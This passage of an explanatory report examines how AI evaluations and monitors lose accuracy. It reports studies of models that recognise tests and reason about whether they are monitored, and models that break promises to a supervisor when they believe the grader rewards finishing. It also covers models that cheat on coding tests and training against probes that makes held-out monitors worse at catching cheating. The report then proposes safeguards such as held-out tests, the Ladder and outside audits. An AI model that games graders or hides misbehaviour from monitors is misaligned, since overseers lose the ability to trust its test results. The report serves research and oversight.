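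A model's awareness of being tested can also grow without any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI studied a stage of training meant only to make its o3 model more capable. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The model also reasoned more about how its work would be graded and whether anyone was monitoring it.

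Later alignment training did not reliably remove the model's reasoning about grading. On an impossible coding task, the share of answers that contained it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a task that tempted the model to falsify records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet say whether the improvement on the second task meant that the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

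In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), who runs Apollo Research, doubts that one company's mistake is to blame. Hobbhahn notes that Claude Opus 4.5 was about as aware of being tested as Sonnet 4.5, despite a different training procedure. In another experiment, researchers removed examples that mentioned testing from the training data, but the behaviour came back. Hobbhahn also asks how to interpret the other 80% of answers when 20% mention a test, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

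*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends examining models during training as well as at the end, because the finished model may no longer show signs that were visible halfway through.

### Siding with the grader

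A model that does what its developer wants and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, using a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. The documents never showed an AI model acting on these preferences.

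The team then gave both copies a coding task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The team used early and late versions of o3 from the same capability training that OpenAI had studied.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
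|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the late version had been tested only under the second belief, it would have looked more honest than the early one. Højmark and colleagues found a similar gap on a task about falsifying records. They also tested a model that had learned during training to cheat on coding tests. Its choices of programming style shifted an average of 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, compared with 33 points for the same model without that training.

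The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. Neither version had been through safety training, so the results do not describe the model that OpenAI released. But the results suggest how training on a behavioural test could fail. If a model follows its grader, correcting it may teach it only that this grader rewards honesty in this kind of situation.

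Training can also fix a model's answers to the standard questions without fixing its behavior elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) took versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained them further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the standard questions, but were about ten times as common, at 0.41%, when the prompt resembled the original coding data.

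That is still a low rate, and the extra training had reduced misalignment in both settings. The gap was much larger when the team mixed good and bad examples from the start. When insecure code made up a fifth of the data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 22.3% when the prompt looked like the coding data. A developer who saw only the first figure would think the model was fine. These were small, artificial experiments, but real training data also mixes a few bad examples with many good ones.

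### The case for training on behavioural tests

In the thought experiment, training changes a model's test result and nothing else. Most of the argument depends on that assumption. If training also corrected about half of the 810 misaligned models that fail, a model that passes would be as likely to be aligned as under the policy of discarding failures, and the company would not have to throw any models away. If it corrected more than that, training on the test would be the better policy. But the company can't tell from the test what share has been corrected, because every model now passes.

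People who favour training on such measures point out that all alignment training already does so. Developers train models on human ratings, the verdicts of other AI models and written examples of good answers, none of which is the same as good behaviour. Many researchers think the resulting models are fairly helpful and honest in ordinary use. On this view, a developer has to choose which measures to train on, and one who finds a fault but refuses to use that information may release a worse model.

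They also argue that a varied set of strong measures is harder to cheat. A model might learn to fool one judge that reads its answers. But if it also had to satisfy a second judge that read its reasoning and a detector that examined its internal activity, behaving well might be the easiest solution to learn. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the measures all miss the same bad behavior.

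An experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) gives the argument some support. The researchers trained small models against probes, which are simple detectors that check a model's internal activity for signs of harmful or dishonest behaviour. When the probe was fixed, it soon stopped reacting, but the harmful answers continued. When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much less common and honesty improved. The versions they selected kept at least 95% of their general ability.

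A newly trained probe could still detect the property almost as well as before, although some researchers had feared that this kind of constant updating would produce models whose internal activity no probe could read. Oddly, though, the models seldom refused harmful requests and often treated them as harmless ones instead. When asked how to make a bomb, one model replied with a recipe for chicken fajitas. That answer is safe and will score well on a measure of harmfulness, but a developer might have preferred a plain refusal.

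Developers can also use what they learn from a test without simply penalising every failure. They can repair a training task that rewarded cheating, or leave the bad examples out of the data. They can work out which general principle the model broke and train it on that principle in many other situations. These methods train less directly against the detector that found the problem, so they reward the model less for avoiding detection.

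Another proposal is to train away everyday faults, such as careless work or cheating on coding tests, but never signs of deliberate scheming. A developer who found signs of scheming would discard the model instead. Critics reply that the two are hard to separate. A model that learns to hide ordinary cheating from a monitor may become harder to monitor for anything else, and the developer would lose the evidence needed to recognise scheming.

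The main argument for keeping some tests out of training is that nothing else can show whether the training worked. A held-out evaluation is a test whose content and results developers don't use to train the model or to decide how to train it. Opponents of strict separation answer that parents don't avoid teaching their children to behave well just to be able to test them later. But parents usually see their children in many unplanned situations, whereas a developer may have to decide whether to release a model before seeing much of its behaviour in real use.

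### Held-out tests can weaken too

Holding a test out of training does not fully protect its accuracy. Training an AI model on another measure can make the test less accurate, even if nobody prepares the model for it.

Researchers recently tried this with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They gave it programming tasks that it could pass either by solving the problem or by cheating. They penalised it whenever one monitor flagged its work as suspicious, and tracked how well monitors not used in the training could still separate cheating from honest work. Some monitors were other AI models that read the answers, with or without the reasoning behind them, and the rest were probes.

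Training against a probe made all the AI monitors considerably worse at this separation, even after the researchers accounted for the decline that occurred without a monitor in training. Training against weak AI monitors also seemed to make the probes worse. But the model rarely fooled a strong monitor, and training against it improved most of the other monitors.

In one run, the researchers trained the model against a weak monitor. At the start, a strong monitor not used in training rated a randomly chosen cheating answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 99.6% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 81%. The strong monitor still rated the cheating answers as suspicious, but it also rated the honest answers as more suspicious than before, probably because the model now wrote both in much the same way.

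A held-out monitor can also go wrong in a way that is easier to repair. Sometimes all the cheating looked less suspicious after training than before, but still more suspicious than honest work. A developer who kept the old alarm threshold would miss much of this cheating, and would catch more by lowering the threshold after training.

The researchers used one small model and one kind of task, and many of their estimates were uncertain. They could not predict which pairs of monitors would affect each other, which is a problem for any company that plans to train on one kind of monitor and check the result with another. The company would need evidence that the second monitor still worked after training, and not having trained on that monitor would not be enough.

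The decline was usually gradual, so a developer who checked the held-out monitors several times during training would be more likely to notice it. But each check also gives the developer a chance to change the training in response. If the developer keeps adjusting it until the held-out results improve, those results have become a training target too.

One way to check a test is to try it on models whose faults are already known. Højmark and colleagues did this before they studied o3. They trained three versions of an open model, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders, and checked whether their method could tell them apart. It mostly could, but on three of the four sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The team thinks that version had not fully learned to please users, which is a reasonable explanation.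 With a new model, though, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a failed measurement could be mistaken for evidence that the model behaves well.

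## Rules for using evaluation scores in release and training

A series of sensible decisions can turn a held-out test into a training target, so a developer needs to write down its rules before seeing any results.

### Which scores can stop a launch

A score should be able to block a launch only if it measures a harm fairly directly and someone outside the product team has checked the data behind it. Most scores are closer to what Bevan and Hood call "tin openers", so a poor result should start an investigation.

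Only a few scores should be able to block a launch. Suppose a company has 20 such tests, and each wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a sound model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test, and managers will soon get used to overruling failed tests. The company can cut that chance to about 5% by repeating any failed test with new questions and blocking the launch only if the model fails again. But it will then miss more of the dangerous models, because a test that fails 90% of them on one attempt will fail only 81% twice in a row.

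Setting the pass mark also requires considering how often users make each kind of request and how bad each failure would be. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates, which leave out both. In one set of tests, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate speech. Hate speech was also nearly three times as common in a collection of real conversations. Multiplying the share of each kind of request that the model didn't refuse by how common that kind is gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate speech. The self-harm failures may still matter more, because this calculation leaves out how bad each failure is.

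Good scores should never be enough to approve a launch. In the same review, 81% of the benchmarks covered only risks their designers had defined in advance, and only 34% came with a statement of the risks they left out. OpenAI could have discovered before the GPT-4o update that it had no test for flattery by going through its published rules for model behaviour and assigning a test or a person to each one.

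### Experts, auditors and changing questions

Expert testers should record their verdicts before they see any scores, and the company should decide in advance how it will handle a warning. It could require a named manager to investigate each warning and reply in writing before the launch. Giving every uneasy tester a veto would be stricter, but it would hold up many good models. Under the written-reply rule, a manager at OpenAI would have had to find out in April 2025 what testers meant by "slightly off", and reading a few dozen conversations might have been enough.

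Outside auditors should see the raw data before a model is released. METR found a miscounted survey answer in Anthropic's evidence, but only after the model was in public use. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) says evaluators should keep the model's full answers, the automated grader's records, the settings, and a label showing whether each run was for debugging, development or the final result. An auditor can use these records to check whether the published score came from the first attempt or a later one.

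The questions should change, and the developer shouldn't know them in advance. An outside evaluator could draw them from a large pool and vary their format, as Koretz recommends for school tests. This makes scores from different years harder to compare. Repeatedly building new questions from the ones that current models get wrong also doesn't work indefinitely. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof by Hardt's group that progress on such tests can stall after a few rounds.

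Every test also needs a review date and a list of events that would bring the review forward. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) recommends both for metrics in general. For an AI test, the events could include a model reciting the answers or the best score passing a set level. OpenAI would have audited SWE-bench Verified at least six months earlier if it had planned to do so once a model scored 70%. The review should start early enough to leave time to build a replacement. Anthropic had no replacement ready when its models outgrew its tests for automated research.

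### Declaring what each test is for

Before training begins, the developer should put each test in one of these groups:

- **Training:** the developer trains the model to raise the score.
- **Development:** the score guides choices about training, but the questions stay out of the training data.
- **Held-out:** the training team sees neither the questions nor the results until it has a finished model.

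A team can move a test from held-out use to development, or from development to training, but never back, because the team can't forget what it has learned from the test.

The International Network recommends a similar division when evaluators adjust the prompts and settings of a test. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for experimenting by hand, 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. A test with 500 questions might be split into groups of 5, 375 and 120. The final result is less precise because it uses fewer questions. If a model scores 80%, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way on 120 questions, compared with three and a half on all 500.

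Splitting a test at random protects only against a model learning particular questions. The 120 final questions have the same style as the rest, so a model that has learned the style will do well on both. The developer should therefore hold out entire types of test as well. For example, it could train for honesty on short written scenarios and check for it in long programming tasks.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes that evaluators register their goals, methods and planned analysis before they start. They could still change the plan, but would have to explain why. This would make it harder for a company to run ten tests and report only the three on which its model did well. Most countries require registration for clinical trials, and it tends to reduce false positive findings. The paper applies the protocol to six AI examples, which suggests that it is usable but not that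 it would make companies report more honestly.

The people who train a model shouldn't control its held-out tests. A separate team inside the company can run them, but it answers to the same managers. In July, NIST, the US government's standards agency, launched an external testing service (NIST, 2026). Organisations supply private data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests without showing the developers the data. The service started with three tests and results for one model, so it is too early to know whether the leading companies will use it.

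### After a held-out test fails

Few companies will throw away an expensive model because of one bad score, so they need a way to repair it that still leaves them with an informative test. One possibility is this:

1. The testing team repeats the test with new questions, in case the failure was due to chance.
2. It describes the problem to the training team in general terms, such as "the model hides failed work", without showing the questions or the model's answers.
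3. The training team looks for the cause using its development tests, and tries to fix it.
4. The testing team checks the repaired model with a different held-out test of the same behaviour, and moves the old test to the development group.
5. The company publishes the number of versions it tested.

Each failure uses up a test, so the company needs several in reserve. It also needs to limit the number of attempts. If the repairs never work and an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing any one held-out test, the chance that at least one version passes within five attempts is 67%. After the last permitted failure, the company should return to an earlier stage of training or abandon the model.

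### Limiting the leak with the Ladder

Good held-out tests are scarce, so developers will want to reuse them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to do this for competitions in which teams submit answers to a hidden test and see their scores on a leaderboard.

Scores alone can reveal a lot about the answers to a hidden test. Suppose the test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows none of the answers submits 500 sets of random guesses. About half will score above 50% by luck. The contestant keeps those and, for each question, picks the answer that most of them gave. This final submission will score about 58% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions.

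The Ladder hides small changes in the score. It uses error rates, so lower is better:

1. Choose a margin, η.
2. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden test.
3. If it beats the best reported rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, report the old best again.

With a margin of one percentage point, a series of submissions might go like this:

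| Submission | True error rate on the hidden test | Rate needed for a new report | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.2% | Any | 30% |
| 2 | 29.6% | Below 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 28.7% | Below 29% | 29% |
| 4 | 28.2% | Below 28% | 29% |
| 5 | 27.4% | Below 28% | 27% |
| 6 | 31.0% | Below 26% | 27% |

The contestant can't tell that submission 4 was slightly better than submission 3, or that submission 6 was much worse than submission 5, so they have little information to exploit.

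Blum and Hardt proved a limit on how wrong the reported rate can be, however cleverly the contestant chooses submissions. With a suitable margin, it will very probably differ from the best submission's error rate on the whole population of similar questions by no more than a constant times

(log(*kn*) ÷ *n*)^(1/3)

Here *n* is the number of hidden questions and *k* is the number of submissions. Because *k* appears only inside the logarithm, extra submissions raise the limit only slowly. On a test with 4,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions raises it by about 11%. On an ordinary leaderboard, the same increase would let the random-guessing trick inflate a score by about 31 points instead of four.

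The Ladder needs a large test, because halving the limit takes eight times as many questions. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) reduces that to about six times as many by adding randomness to the method.

Blum and Hardt also built a version that sets the margin automatically. When they attacked it with random guesses on 4,000 hidden labels, the scores it reported were only slightly biased. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed, so honest contestants would have lost little, but that competition had little overfitting to correct. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which covers more than 100 competitions, also found little evidence of serious overfitting. One explanation is that researchers who only check whether a new version clearly beats the old one are already following something like the Ladder.

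An AI company could show its training team only the Ladder's reports. The people who decide on release would still need the actual score, because the Ladder would not show when the latest version had got worse. The company would also have to consider how many teams it has when deciding how many test questions it needs. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a result in which the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts, so ten teams that pooled their results could need ten times as many questions as one team.

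The proof assumes that the hidden questions are a random sample of the cases that matter. A fixed set of photographs can come close to this. But if a model recognises tests and misbehaves only outside them, in 9% of real conversations, the Ladder will report an error rate near zero. That rate is correct for test-like conversations but useless for predicting what users will experience. The Ladder also can't prevent leaks that bypass the score, such as training data that resembles the test.

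### What each protection costs

Several of these rules are versions of strategies that Manheim describes for metrics in general. Each makes gaming harder, but at a price.

| Strategy | How it helps | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | People can't prepare for a measure they don't know | They work it out over time, and may trust it less |
| Randomisation | Exploiting any one measure pays off less often | It can seem unfair, and rewards follow the real goal less closely |
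| Several measures | People can't neglect as much of the work | The system is more complicated, and each measure needs checking |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Nobody can aim at it in advance | Feedback comes late, and the person choosing can play favourites |
| Human judgement | Judges can notice sloppy work that the numbers miss | It takes time, and people can flatter the judges |
| A fixed standard instead of the highest possible score | There is less reason to push the score to extremes | People may stop improving once they reach the standard |

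Adding measures doesn't help if the same trick works on all of them. A model that recognises tests could pass ten honesty tests as easily as one. A fixed limit can also become a target. Manheim cites airlines that scheduled crews as close to the legal maximum as possible once they had to record working hours. AI companies might similarly build models that fall just within a risk limit.

Choosing the measure afterwards is fairer if the company publishes a full list of possible measures in advance and lets an outsider drop only those that someone has gamed. Manheim also recommends a low-effort precaution called pre-gaming, in which people try to think of ways to cheat a measure before anyone adopts it. For example, an AI company could ask one team to try to raise a test's score without improving the model.

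### What governments ask and developers promise

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how makers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing it is voluntary. Its safety chapter applies to models that pose what the law calls systemic risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, summarises the parts about testing in *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). According to this summary, companies that sign must use up-to-date methods to bring out a model's full abilities and to reduce the chance that it deceives its testers. The tests must also match the resources of people who might misuse the model. This should make it harder for a company to get a reassuring result by testing half-heartedly.

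The companies must also have qualified outsiders assess the risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators should get adequate access, for example to the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if its model is about as safe as one that has already met the requirements. The online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this comparison rests partly on benchmark scores. A company's scores could therefore help exempt it from outside evaluation.

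American guidance is also voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft guide in January and invited comments until the end of March. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, Smith (2026) reports that the draft advises evaluators to write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, guard against leaked answers, report uncertainty, and avoid claiming more than the test supports.

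The International Network's guide builds on the NIST draft but mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, so it would have been little help with sycophancy. The network does ask evaluators to report when a model writes that it is being tested, and warns that a model may detect a test without writing that it has.

Developers have also made their own commitments, such as Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI's promise to let testers' doubts stop a release, but both companies still make the final decision.

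### Which rules people have tried

| Rule | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for dangerous abilities in advance | In use at AI companies | Anthropic's models outgrew several of its tests |
| Record expert verdicts before scores | Proposal | None of the cases tested it |
| Have outsiders check the data | In use in medicine and AI | Checks have found errors, but their effect on gaming is unclear |
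| Use hidden, varied questions | Long-standing practice in American schools | A low-stakes national test exposed inflated state scores |
| Set review dates and triggers | Proposal for AI tests | OpenAI retired its coding benchmark without a published trigger |
| Register plans in advance | Standard in clinical trials, new in AI | Registration tends to reduce false positives in research |
| Keep some tests out of training | Standard in machine learning | It works well for fixed tests, less reliably for behaviour |
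| Use a new held-out test after each failure | Proposal | None of the cases tested it |
| Report scores through the Ladder | Experimental | It worked in a simulated attack and on one past competition |

### Secrecy, discretion and self-assessment

Hidden tests make a company harder to hold to account. Epoch AI could find faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public, and a private test could have the same faults for years without outsiders noticing. Someone outside the company therefore has to see the questions. NIST's new service keeps the data hidden but still publishes each model's name, task and score, along with the uncertainty.

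A company could also publish a test's questions when it retires the test, except those that would help someone build a weapon. This would let outsiders check old decisions. Bevan and Hood proposed something similar for hospitals. But as the Texas school test showed, publication works only if the next test differs in style as well as content.

Manheim points out that managers who can apply metrics selectively can use them to disguise decisions made for other reasons. In a release decision, that reason could be commercial pressure. But removing managers' discretion entirely would tie companies to thresholds that models outgrow. A better rule would let managers hold back a model that passed every test, but require an outsider's agreement to release one that failed a blocking test. Managers would also publish each override with the reasons for it. The rule would sometimes delay a harmless model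 because a test was faulty, so the outsider would need to respond quickly.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers mostly evaluate their own models. Carro and colleagues note that commercial developers have a strong incentive to present their systems well, and that their reports rarely explain why they chose some tests and not others. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, because an evaluator who needs the company's permission to test the next model has a reason to be lenient about the current one. Outside reviewers' time is also limited, with access before a release ranging from none to more than 20 working days.

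A regulator or an industry body could choose the evaluator, set the fee and guarantee a minimum period of access. The evaluator would also need the right to publish its conclusions without the company's approval. Companies legitimately worry that the deep access needed for a useful assessment also makes it easier to steal or tamper with a model. Evaluators could address much of that concern by working on the company's own computers under strict security, as long as the company couldn't choose which results they took away.
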